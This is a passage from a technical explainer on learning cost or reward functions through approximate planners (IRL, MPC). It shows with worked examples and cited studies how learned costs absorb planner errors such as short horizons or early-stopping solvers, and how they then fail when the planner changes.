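# Learned cost functions that absorb their planner's errors, and what happens when the planner changes

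## How a cost is learned through a planner

Robots, self-driving cars and many industrial controllers choose their actions by minimising a cost, a function that gives low scores to the states and actions the designer wants and high scores to those the designer wants to avoid. The procedure that searches for low-cost actions is the planner. Writing a cost by hand is laborious because a car has to be quick and comfortable as well as safe, and it is seldom obvious how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a sharp swerve. Engineers therefore often learn the cost from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person, robot or program that already does the task well. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and usually speak of a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. Control engineers call much the same problem inverse optimal control. *A Survey of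 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the aim as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, so that nobody has to specify them by hand.

A common way to learn a cost function is to run a planner on a trial cost, compare the resulting plan with the demonstrations, and adjust the cost until they match. But practical planners use approximations, and the adjusted cost can compensate for the errors these introduce. It then works with the planner used to fit it but may produce poor plans with any other.

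### A car choosing a lane

Suppose a car comes up behind a slower vehicle while the next lane is free. The state is the position and speed of both vehicles, and an action is a setting of the steering and the accelerator. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the two fields, adds a stage cost for every pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that gives later costs less weight. The goal is to minimise the expected sum of the discounted stage costs over the whole task.

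Suppose a driving task lasts 15 steps and γ is 1. Driving behind a lorry costs 1 per step in lost speed, and driving behind a car that is only slightly too slow costs 0.25 per step. A lane change has a one-time cost of 4 and restores full speed immediately. Changing lanes therefore has the lower total cost behind the lorry (4 against 15), but staying does behind the car (3.75 against 4). These numbers define the true cost, which is the one the demonstrator or designer cares about, and the demonstrator minimises it perfectly.

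A machine can rarely work out the best course for every contingency of a long task. Model predictive control (MPC) replaces that problem with a smaller one and solves it again and again. From the current state s, the planner looks for the actions u₀, u₁, … that minimise

Σₖ γᵏ C(xₖ, uₖ) + γᴷ V(x_K), with x₀ = s and xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ),

where the sum runs over k = 0, …, K − 1. K is the horizon, the number of future steps that the planner considers. The function f is its dynamics model, a prediction of how the state will change, and V is a terminal cost that stands for everything beyond the horizon. The controller carries out only the first action, observes the state that results, and starts over from there. Reiter and colleagues note that a good terminal cost permits a shorter horizon, though many controllers simply set it to zero. Computing time limits K, but the limit is moving: Bravo-Palacios,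 Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboMPC*, replanned in real time on a full-size racing car with more than 8,000 planned points.

### The fitting problem

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the cost, such as the weight on a lane change, and write C_θ for the cost they define. Let P stand for the planner in the widest sense: the solver, the horizon, the starting guess and the dynamics model together. Learning the cost then means finding

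θ* = arg min_θ Σᵢ D(τᵢ, P(C_θ, sᵢ)).

Here τᵢ is the i-th demonstration, sᵢ is its starting state, P(C_θ, sᵢ) is what the planner does from that state, and D measures the mismatch, for instance as the squared distance between the two paths. *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for human arm movements. It also fixes the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight would not change the best plan. The problem has two levels. An outer optimisation reduces the misfit to the data, and for each trial value of θ, an inner optimisation solves the control problem. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026) sets out the problem in the same way.

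Other versions of IRL replace the single planned path with a probability distribution over paths and look for the cost that makes the demonstrations most probable. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), a paper on cost learning for driving, notes that such methods often still need an inner loop of planning or policy inference during learning.

*Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a real counterpart of the lane example. Its cost is a weighted sum of squared terms for the difference between the car's speed and the limit, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), steering, and distance and heading relative to the lane's centre line. A neural network predicts where the surrounding traffic will go and proposes a plan for the next five seconds, which a solver then improves. Huang and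 colleagues trained the system on 113,622 short recordings of human driving. They fixed the weights on collisions and red lights at high values and learned the rest by comparing the planned path with the one the human took.

### How the correction reaches the cost

A programmer could tune one or two weights by trying many values, but for the thousands of parameters in a neural network, it helps to know which direction to move each one. Finding these directions requires differentiating the planner's output with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the mismatch D is the sensitivity of D to the planned path multiplied by the sensitivity of the path to θ. A planner that supplies the path's sensitivity to θ is called differentiable.

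One way to get the gradient is to unroll the solver, which means treating it as one long calculation. If the solver improves its plan in 20 small steps, the program records all 20 and passes the gradient back through each. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues say this can be slow and use a lot of memory. Amos and Yarats (2020) add in *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method* that what is learned this way can overfit to the number or size of the solver's steps.

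The alternative ignores how the solver reached its answer. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) introduced it for learning both the cost and the dynamics of a controller by imitation. At an optimal plan τ, a set of equations F(τ, θ) = 0 holds, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions; roughly, they state that no small permitted change would lower the cost. If θ shifts slightly, the plan has to shift so that the equations go on holding:

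(∂F/∂τ) dτ + (∂F/∂θ) dθ = 0.

Solving this linear system for dτ gives the sensitivity without any record of the solver's steps. In the 2018 work, the equations come from a convex approximation to the control problem, taken at the point where the solver converges. If the solver stops before converging, the equations do not hold at the plan it returns, and the gradient describes a different plan.

Limits on actions or states also make learning harder. A car held at the speed limit drives at the same speed whether the weight on lost time is 5 or 6. Small changes in that weight don't affect its speed until the limit stops binding, at which point the gradient jumps from zero. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU* (2026) identifies these jumps near constraint boundaries as one of the two main obstacles to learning through MPC, and smooths them by replacing the hard limit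 with a penalty that rises steeply as the plan approaches the limit.

A derivative-free search needs none of this machinery. It proposes some values of θ, runs the planner on each, scores the results and uses the scores to choose the next proposals. Dahmani and colleagues report that researchers often solve the two-level problem in this way, although it takes a great many planner runs. Their own gradient-based method cut the computing time to about a quarter on recorded arm movements. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a derivative-free method, to tune the MPC of their racing car, measuring success by lap speed instead of demonstrations. The car drove markedly faster than with hand-tuned settings. Gradient-based and derivative-free methods search for the same minimum, so if the best-fitting cost is one that offsets a fault in the planner, both will tend towards it.

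### What the demonstrations can test

In the fitting formula, the cost C is an input to the planner P, and only P's output is compared with the demonstrations. An error in C can therefore cancel an error in P, leaving the mismatch as small as if both were correct.

In the lane example, suppose the car's planner has a horizon of three steps, no terminal cost and the true weight of 4 on a lane change. Behind the lorry, the planner compares a cost of 3 for three steps of lost speed with a cost of 4 for changing lanes, and stays. One step later it makes the same comparison and stays again, so the car follows the lorry to the end, for a total cost of 15. The demonstrator changed lanes, which the planner reproduces only if the weight is below 3. The demonstrator also stayed behind the slightly slow car, which requires a weight above 0.75. Any weight between 0.75 and 3 fits the two demonstrations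 perfectly, but the true weight, 4, is outside this range.

When the same fit is run with a planner that covers all 15 steps, the weight must lie between 3.75 and 15. This range includes the true value of 4 and does not overlap the range found with the three-step planner. If the 15-step planner uses a weight of 2, learned with the three-step planner, the car pulls out around the slightly slow car, which the demonstrator never did. The better planner therefore does worse with the learned cost. The gap between 2 and 4 is an absorbed error, a part of the learned cost that only offsets a fault of the planner. Running the cost unchanged with another planner is called a planner swap.

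Adjusting a single weight cannot always cancel the planner's error. Suppose another demonstration has a lorry that signals and leaves the road after three steps. The demonstrator waits, because waiting costs 3 and overtaking costs 4. Over three steps, however, the planner calculates the same cost for this lorry as for one that stays on the road, so no single weight on lane changes reproduces both cases, and the poor fit is a warning. A penalty for overtaking a signalling vehicle would let the cost fit both cases and so remove the warning. The more freely a cost can vary, the more planner error it can absorb. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case, in which the cost is just the distance from the ideal actions. This cost encodes which actions are ideal but not why, yet a short-sighted planner using it will produce those actions,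 provided its solver converges.

Jain and colleagues also name four faults of MPC planners that a cost can offset, and in driving simulations they found costs that did so for each:

- The horizon is too short. The price of an action falls inside it and the benefit outside, as with the lane change behind the lorry.
- The solver is imperfect. It improves the plan it started from and can stop at a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves although a quite different plan is better. It may also run out of time. A car that has to brake first and then merge behind its neighbour may never find that manoeuvre from a starting guess of driving straight on.
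- The dynamics model is wrong. If a steady crosswind is missing from it, the car drifts to one side of where the plan puts it.
- The planner does not anticipate its own replanning. It optimises a fixed sequence of actions as though it had to carry out all of them, when in fact it will observe the road again after one step. Behind a driver who may move either left or right, it slows down and picks a lane at once, where waiting a moment would show which lane is free.

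The system of Huang and colleagues uses the error in the planned path to correct both its predictions of how other cars will move and the weights in its cost function. The predictions can also be checked against what the other cars did in the recordings, but the recordings contain no correct values for the weights, so little else constrains the learned cost. The planner also differed between training and testing, because the solver ran for at most 2 iterations in training, to save time, and up to 50 in testing.

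### Imitation and recovery

People fit a cost either to imitate a demonstrator or to recover the demonstrator's true cost. In imitation, the goal is a controller that behaves like the demonstrator when used with the same planner in situations like those in the recordings. An absorbed planner error is then harmless and even useful, because it makes a limited planner act better than it would on the true cost. In recovery, the goal is to use the true cost with a different planner or to learn what the demonstrator wants, so an absorbed error makes the result less accurate.

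A good fit is evidence only of successful imitation. Testing on fresh demonstrations with the same planner does not change this, since the absorbed error helps there just as it did in fitting. More data do not remove the error either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for one broad class of methods, the excess divergence between the expert's and the learner's behaviour and the squared error in the estimated reward parameters both shrink in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The result holds even when no reward in the class explains the expert, but the parameter error is then measured from the best-fitting parameters, which need not be anyone's true ones. In the lane example, fitting a million demonstrations through the three-step planner would only determine the wrong range more precisely.

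How well a method recovers the reward is hard to measure directly. Arora and Doshi point out that comparing two reward functions number by number is not very informative, because rescaling a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. They prefer to compare how well the learned and the demonstrated behaviour score on the true reward. That requires knowing the true reward, which is possible in a simulation but not when a person drives the car.

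This distinction matters because one of the main reasons to learn a cost is to reuse it in new conditions. Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that a reward transfers better than a policy (a fixed rule from states to actions), because a small change in the environment can make the policy useless while the underlying preferences stay the same. This argument holds for a true reward, but a reward that has absorbed a planner's errors partly describes that planner, and there is no reason to expect that part to transfer.

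Recovery also depends on how the demonstrator chooses. A fault in P is a departure from the demonstrator's way of choosing, so if the human driver also thinks only three steps ahead, a three-step planner is the right one to fit through. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the assumed link between reward and behaviour the model of behaviour, and notes that many rewards remain possible even with a given model and a perfectly known policy. The demonstrations alone do not supply the model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a policy cannot be split uniquely into a planner and a reward.

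## How a short planning horizon enters the cost

In the lane example, a three-step horizon pushed the weight on a lane change below its true value. A more flexible cost can compensate far more completely by scoring each state on everything likely to follow from it. A planner that looks one step ahead then acts as though it had looked to the end of the task. MacGlashan and Littman (2015) turned this effect into a method in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, chiefly to save computing time. They use rewards instead of costs, so higher numbers are better.

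A program that infers a reward handles new states better than one that copies actions state by state, but planning to the end of a long task may take too long. MacGlashan and Littman therefore fit the reward through a planner whose horizon h the designer can choose. A horizon of zero amounts to copying actions, and an unlimited horizon gives standard IRL. With an intermediate horizon, the planner runs faster than in standard IRL but looks less far ahead.

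### Fitting a reward through a planner that looks h steps ahead

Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) the reward for that transition. The planner works out what each state is worth with h steps to go from what its successors are worth with h − 1 steps to go:

Qₕ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Vₕ₋₁(s′)],

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ Qₕ(s, a), with V₀(s) = 0.

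Qₕ(s, a) is the most reward the planner can expect over h steps if it starts in state s with action a. The planner takes the action with the highest Qₕ, then replans with a full h steps. The error comes from setting V₀(s) = 0, which gives every state where the plan ends a value of zero, whether that state is next to the goal or in a dead end.

Demonstrators make mistakes, so MacGlashan and Littman assume that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, without always choosing the best one:

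π(a | s) = exp(β Qₕ(s, a)) / Σ_{a′} exp(β Qₕ(s, a′)).

This rule is called a softmax. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of π(a | s) over every recorded state-action pair, and the fitted reward maximizes this product. MacGlashan and Littman search for it by gradient ascent. The maximum in the recursion has no derivative where two actions tie, so they replace it with an average of the Q-values weighted by π. The recursion then computes the gradient along with the values.

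With h = 1, the recursion has only one line left: Q₁(s, a) is the expected reward of the next transition. A demonstrator who plans for the whole task instead goes by the true reward R* plus the discounted long-run value V* of the state that the action leads to. The one-step planner can reproduce this demonstrator if the learned reward supplies the missing part:

R̂(s′) = R*(s′) + γ V*(s′).

In a task where only the goal gives a reward, the true reward R* is zero nearly everywhere, so the learned reward R̂ consists almost entirely of the value term. It rises steadily towards the goal, as the long-run value function does. MacGlashan and Littman point out that the learned reward has less to supply when the horizon is longer, and that with a long enough horizon, the best fit may be the true reward. At horizon zero, they define the reward over state-action pairs, and the learned reward tends to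 resemble the long-run Q-function.

### The grid test

MacGlashan and Littman tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid. Entering the blue goal cell gave a reward of 1, entering a red, green or purple cell gave -10, and entering any other cell gave 0. They gave the method four optimal paths and ran ten steps of gradient ascent. They then tested the agent from two new starting places and, in a third trial, moved the goal. For comparison, they trained a decision tree to map states directly to actions. The table shows how many obstacles the agent hit on its way to the goal.

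| Method | New start 1 | New start 2 | Moved goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 4 | never arrived | 0.27 s |
| Horizon 0 | never arrived | never arrived | never arrived | 0.40 s |
| Horizon 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| Horizon 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| Horizon 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

A single step of lookahead was enough to reach the goal in all three trials. MacGlashan and Littman also mapped the reward learned at horizon 6 next to the true reward and its long-run value function. The true reward, which generated the demonstrations, changes abruptly from cell to cell, while the value function slopes smoothly towards the goal. The learned reward has this slope too, and resembles the value function more than it resembles the true reward.

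However, the table does not isolate the effect of the horizon, because the runs used different features. At horizon 45 the reward could depend only on the type of the cell. At the shorter horizons it could also depend on the distance to the nearest cell of each type. A reward based only on cell type cannot increase gradually towards the goal, so the horizon-45 reward could do little to compensate for a short horizon, even if it had needed to. The distance features made the other rewards well suited to this. Each reward was also tested only at the horizon used to fit it, so the results don't show how the horizon-6 reward would perform with 45 steps of lookahead.

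Another of their tests shows more directly that a reward can work without describing what the demonstrator wanted. An underpowered car has to escape from a valley by rocking back and forth. In the only demonstration, the car started at the top of the back slope and drove straight down and out, without rocking. When the car started from the valley floor instead, both methods that copied actions failed, but the reward fitted at horizon 1 got it out in 147 steps. The demonstrated car had been slowest on the back slope, so the fitted reward favoured being on that slope at low speed. The car therefore backed up, ran forward until it lost momentum, and backed up again, until it was in much the same position as the car in the demonstration. The demonstrator wanted to leave the valley, and was on the back slope only because the recording began there.

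The compensation is also incomplete in practice. In a simulated moon landing from a distant starting point, the lander took 242, 115 and 72 steps to reach the pad with rewards fitted at horizons 1, 3 and 5, respectively. Most of the reward's 12 features were tied to position, and such features can only approximate a value function.

### A reward that fails with one more step of lookahead

A small example shows what can go wrong when the horizon changes. A corridor has three cells, 0, 1 and 2, with a goal G beyond cell 2. At each step a robot can move one cell in either direction or stay still. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under the true reward, cell 2 is worth 1, cell 1 is worth 0.9 and cell 0 is worth 0.81.

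Suppose the learned reward depends only on the cell the robot enters. The formula for R̂ gives 1 for G, 0.9 for cell 2, 0.81 for cell 1 and 0.729 for cell 0. A one-step planner picks the neighbouring cell with the highest reward, so the robot goes straight to G. The planner's score for every action exactly equals the demonstrator's long-run Q-value. Even if the demonstrator sometimes errs according to the softmax rule, a one-step planner using the same rule would choose each action with the same probability as the demonstrator in every cell, so no other reward could fit the demonstrations better.

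When the planner looks two steps ahead from cell 2, entering G immediately scores 1, because the episode then ends. Staying in cell 2 and entering G one step later scores 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, so the robot stays. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it never enters G, even though every plan it makes ends with entering G. Looking three steps ahead only widens the gap, since waiting twice and then entering scores 2.52. With this better planner, the robot earns none of the true reward, whereas it earned all of it with the one-step planner.

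The reason is double counting. Over h steps, the learned reward gives a plan through the states s₁, …, sₕ its true rewards plus

γ V*(s₁) + γ² V*(s₂) + … + γʰ V*(sₕ).

Each V* already includes everything that follows. A one-step plan has one V* term, which correctly represents the rest of the task. A two-step plan has two, so it gets credit for being near the goal and then again for still being near it a step later.

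### The portable version of the same reward

People who write rewards by hand ran into this problem long ago. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Their answer is a difference of potentials. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

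to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping. Entering a good state earns a bonus, but leaving it costs the same bonus, so nobody can gain by lingering or going round in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment.

Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give an example of an unsafe bonus. A simulated bicycle loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction and subtracts nothing for moves away, riding in circles earns more points than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a learning program did this, riding a simulated bicycle around its starting point in circles of 20 to 50 metres. The slides also give a short proof that shaping is safe. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the long-run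 Q-function shows that each action's new Q-value is the old one minus Φ(s). All the actions available in a state lose the same amount, so their order does not change.

In the corridor, the natural potential is the long-run value itself. The reward for a move is then R*(s′) + γ V*(s′) − V*(s), which is the arrival reward minus the value of the cell the robot is leaving:

| From cell | Move | Arrival reward | Shaped reward |
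|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | enter G | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | stay | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 | back to 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| 1 | on to 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | stay | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| 1 | back to 0 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 0 | on to 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0 | stay | 0.729 | −0.081 |

Every step towards G scores 0 and every other action scores less. From cell 2, entering G immediately totals 0, while waiting a step and then entering totals −0.1. Over any number of steps, a plan that heads straight for G totals 0, and any detour or delay makes the total negative.

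The theorem of Ng and colleagues concerns planners with no limit on their horizon, so it does not by itself explain why this reward works at short ones. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, supply the missing step. When a planner adds up a shaped reward over h steps, the potentials in the middle cancel, and what remains is

(true rewards over h steps) + γʰ Φ(sₕ) − Φ(s₀).

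The last term is the same for every plan that starts in s₀, so it cannot affect the choice between them. The planner therefore acts as if it were maximizing the true reward plus a terminal value Φ on the last state. If Φ equals V*, this terminal value is what the planner would have found by planning further ahead, so it fully corrects for the short horizon, provided the planner makes no other errors. Designers can use this result to build rewards deliberately for short-horizon planners. With any other potential, a short-horizon planner may still choose badly where one with an unlimited horizon would not.

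### What a one-step fit cannot detect

With a one-step planner, the arrival reward and the shaped reward give every set of demonstrations the same likelihood, so they cannot be distinguished by fitting. They differ with longer lookahead, where the arrival reward fails at two steps and the shaped reward works at any number. The likelihoods are equal because subtracting V*(s) from the score of every action in state s multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax formula by the same factor, exp(−β V*(s)), which cancels and leaves every action's probability unchanged.

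The same cancellation occurs for any number b(s) subtracted from the costs of all the actions in a state. A one-step fit therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. Its learned value depends on the features, the initial weights and any penalty on large weights, none of which depend on the demonstrator. A fit through a two-step planner would rule out the corridor's arrival reward, because a two-step planner with that reward would wait in cell 2, while the demonstrator goes in.

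A reward that depends only on the arrival state cannot take the shaped form, because V*(s) belongs to the state the robot is leaving. In the corridor, β and exact action probabilities determine the four numbers except for a constant added to all of them. Adjusting that constant is enough when the episode ends at G. Subtracting 1 from every number penalizes each step outside G, so the robot scores higher by getting there sooner. If G instead leads back to cell 0 and the task goes on forever, changing the constant shifts the score of every two-step plan equally and doesn't affect which plan the robot chooses. With the values recalculated for this endless task, waiting in cell 2 and then entering G scores about 5.2 over two steps, while entering at once scores about 4.8, so the robot again waits forever.

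Rewards of this restricted kind are common. The features that MacGlashan and Littman used at horizons of one or more describe a single state, so the slope in their horizon-6 reward cannot have been the shaped form. The reward might still have worked at horizon 45, because its distance terms may have penalised delay as the constant does in the corridor. Only swapping the planner would have shown whether it worked.

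### Why a shorter horizon can imitate better

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a short horizon can be an advantage, not only a limitation that the reward has to make up for. When demonstrations are scarce, fitting the reward and acting with a horizon shorter than the demonstrator's own often reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour better than using the correct horizon.

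They state their result in terms of the discount factor, which works as a soft horizon. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight, and with γ = 0.9 only about 35%. Let γ₀ be the demonstrator's discount factor and γ̂ the one used both to fit the reward and to act on it. The quantity of interest is the loss, meaning the largest amount, over all starting states, by which the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator's when the true reward and γ₀ are the measure. The proof arrives at a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

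loss ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²] · √( ln(|S| |Π| / δ) / (2N) ) + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)].

R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| the number of states, and N the number of recorded state–action pairs. |Π| is the number of different policies that are optimal at γ̂ for at least one permitted reward.

The square-root term reflects the error from having too few demonstrations. It shrinks as N grows and rises with γ̂, partly through the factor in front and partly because a longer horizon makes more policies possible. A far-sighted planner will cross the whole grid for a distant reward, so a misplaced reward can spoil its actions in many states that the demonstrations never visited. With a short-sighted planner, the same mistake affects only nearby states. The other term is the loss from acting short-sightedly, and it falls to zero when γ̂ reaches γ₀. Since one term rises with γ̂ and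 the other falls, their sum can be smallest at a value of γ̂ below γ₀.

The bound is more informative about the direction of the effect than its size. In a grid of 100 cells with γ̂ = γ₀ = 0.99, the bound stays above the largest possible loss until there are more than 90,000 recorded actions. The claim that a longer horizon allows more policies also depends on restricting the rewards. Under every permitted reward, each state has exactly one action with the highest immediate reward. The proof counts a single optimal policy at γ̂ = 0, which assumes that all permitted rewards agree on that action in each state. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that without some such restriction, any policy could be optimal. A reward that scores every action in every state separately can reproduce any policy without lookahead, so shortening the horizon would not reduce the set of allowed policies.

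The experiments support the practical claim more strongly than the bound does. Xu and colleagues adapted two standard IRL methods and tested them on two kinds of grid task, one with a few rewarding goal cells and the other with rewards that depend on nearby objects. The demonstrator's discount factor was always 0.99. They counted an error for each state in which the learned policy's action differed from the demonstrator's. The best γ̂ was below 0.99 for both methods, in all four tasks and for every amount of data. With little data, the number of errors typically fell to a minimum as γ̂ rose, then climbed sharply.

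The best value also changed with the amount of data. It was high when there were very few demonstrations, because some planning ahead was then the only way to guess what to do in unvisited states. It fell as the data grew, then rose again once there was enough to reduce the risk of overfitting. To choose γ̂, Xu and colleagues fitted a reward to 80% of the data for each of 20 candidate values and kept the value whose reward best predicted the other 20%. This did almost as well as choosing with access to the demonstrator's action in every state.

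The reward learned at the better-performing horizon is not necessarily more accurate. Xu and colleagues scored the actions each reward produced when used with the discount factor it was fitted with. By that measure, the corridor's arrival reward is perfect at one step, since it produces no wrong action in any cell. The bound doesn't guarantee an accurate reward either. Its proof limits the distance from the true reward to the closest reward compatible with the estimated policy, but a fitting method may well return a different compatible one. Xu and colleagues propose learning the reward and the horizon jointly. That is good advice for imitation, but it also means that the reward alone may be of little use with another horizon.

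### When the assumed horizon is not the demonstrator's

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied experts who share one reward but discount the future differently, such as doctors who agree on what a good outcome is but differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. Most IRL methods require the analyst to fix the discount factors beforehand. Yao and colleagues examined how fixing them wrongly affects the learned rewards when the experts' choices follow a softmax-like rule.

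The question reduces to a system of linear equations. The unknowns are the reward of each state and, for every expert, the long-run value of each state. Each expert's observed probability of taking each action in each state gives one equation. If the discount factors are wrong, the system may have no solution, which at least alerts the analyst to an error. But it may also have exactly one solution, up to a constant, and this reward reproduces every expert's behavior perfectly but is not necessarily the true one.

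In a small test domain with two experts, Yao and colleagues tried pairs of discount factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For every pair, exactly one reward reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. Since all of them fitted the original behaviour exactly, the quality of the fit could not be used to predict which ones would fail.

In all three test domains, once a third expert was added, only the true discount factors allowed any reward to fit. Each additional expert adds one unknown per state, the expert's value function, but as many equations per state as there are actions, so a wrong assumption is less likely to satisfy them all. A single demonstrator provides no such check, so a good fit at one discount factor does not guarantee good behaviour at another.

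### Short horizons on harder tasks

Grid worlds are small enough to plan through completely, but for a walking robot with dozens of continuous variables, a short horizon may be the only feasible choice. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) presents a method for such systems that needs only a simulator and recordings of the expert's states.

At each time step, the method samples many random control sequences of length K, simulates them, and gives more weight to those with lower cost under the current cost function. The plan is the weighted average of these sequences. The method then compares the simulated paths with what the expert did over the same K steps. It lowers the cost of states along the expert's path and raises the cost of states along the planner's low-cost paths. These two effects cancel once the paths match. Finally, the method carries out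 the first control in the plan and repeats the process.

The learned part of the cost depends only on the state, and a fixed quadratic term penalises large controls. Xu, Gao and Hsu chose this form so the cost would describe the expert's intention independently of noise in the controls. But like the corridor's arrival reward, a cost on states alone cannot take the shaped form, so any correction it learns for a short horizon is liable to be counted once per planned step when the horizon grows.

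They varied K, the number of steps planned ahead, on a 1,000-step task for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and fitted a new cost each time. The score settled at about 1,100 with K = 5, 3,072 with K = 20 and 3,083 with K = 100, while the expert scored about 3,222. The cost was a neural network, in principle flexible enough to make up for much of the missing foresight, but at K = 5 the fitting did not find such a cost. Going from 20 to 100 steps raised the score by only 11 points and took more than ten times as much simulated experience. Because each cost was run only with the K it was fitted for, these results do not show whether the cost learned at 20 steps would still work at 100.

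Xu, Gao and Hsu tested their costs under one changed condition, noise in the controls. They learned each cost without noise, then added noise and optimised the behaviour again under the same cost. The table gives the resulting returns alongside the expert's returns under the same noise, all as fractions of the expert's return without noise.

| Task | Learned cost, no noise | Learned cost, noise 0.2 | Learned cost, noise 0.5 | Expert, noise 0.2 | Expert, noise 0.5 |
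|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Walker | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Ant | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Car racing | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Both the learned costs and the expert perform much worse under noise. On the lunar lander, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Ant, the learned cost does about as well under heavy noise as the expert, or slightly better, so most of the decline there comes from the task becoming harder. On Hopper, however, the learned cost starts 5 points behind the expert and ends 23 points behind, which suggests that something in it suited only the noise-free system. The learned cost still holds up better than the strongest competing method, which falls to 0.62 on Hopper and 0.22 on Walker.

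This is evidence that a cost fitted through a short horizon can still work when the world changes, but it leaves open whether the cost can work with a different planner. Xu, Gao and Hsu warn that because their planner searches locally, around its current plan, it "may tie the learned cost with the optimizer". They left testing with a different optimiser for later work.

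## How an unfinished or local search enters the cost

Xu, Gao and Hsu warn about the solver. Even with a long horizon and a perfect model of the world, a solver can run out of steps or stop at a local optimum, and a cost fitted through it can compensate for either fault.

### A solver that stops early

Suppose a car passes a cyclist, and the whole plan is one number y, the distance in metres that the car moves sideways. The cost is ½a(y − c)², where c is the ideal distance and a sets how steeply the cost rises on either side of it. The solver starts from y = 0, which means driving straight on, and takes K steps of gradient descent. Each step moves y downhill by the slope, a(y − c), times a step size α. This multiplies the remaining distance to c by 1 − αa, so after K steps

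y_K = c (1 − (1 − αa)^K).

With a = 1, α = 0.1 and K = 10, the solver covers about 65% of the distance to c. If the demonstrator moved over by 1 metre and the fit adjusts only c, it has to set c to 1/0.651, or about 1.535. The solver then stops at exactly 1 metre, matching the demonstration, but the minimum of the learned cost is about half a metre beyond where the demonstrator stopped. A solver that takes more steps towards that minimum will overshoot the demonstration.

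Many other costs fit this demonstration equally well:

| Learned cost | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, c = 1.535 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| a = 1.22, c = 1.37 | 0.66 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| a = 10, c = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −y (no minimum) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | never |

The cost with a = 10 still works if the number of steps changes, because it is steep enough for the solver to reach the minimum in one step and stay there. But if the step size doubles to 0.2, the solver alternates between 0 and 2 forever. The cost −y has no minimum, yet it can also match the demonstration exactly, because ten steps of 0.1 happen to stop at the right place.

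The data do not favour the steep cost. If the fit adjusts both a and c by small gradient steps, starting from a = 1 and c = 1, it reaches the cost in the second row of the table and stops, because the mismatch is then zero. Computing the gradient from the optimality conditions instead of unrolling the solver does not help either. When only c can change, that formula assumes the plan moves by the full change in c, although it actually moves by 65% of it. The gradient still has the right sign, so the fit raises c until the ten-step solver stops at 1 metre.

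The size of the effect depends on how far from the minimum the solver stops. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature, reaches the minimum of any quadratic in one step, so the cost has no error to absorb. The driving system of Huang and colleagues ran its solver for fewer iterations in training than in testing, but this puts it at risk only to the extent that the training runs stopped short of the minimum.

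### Learned energies and the number of steps

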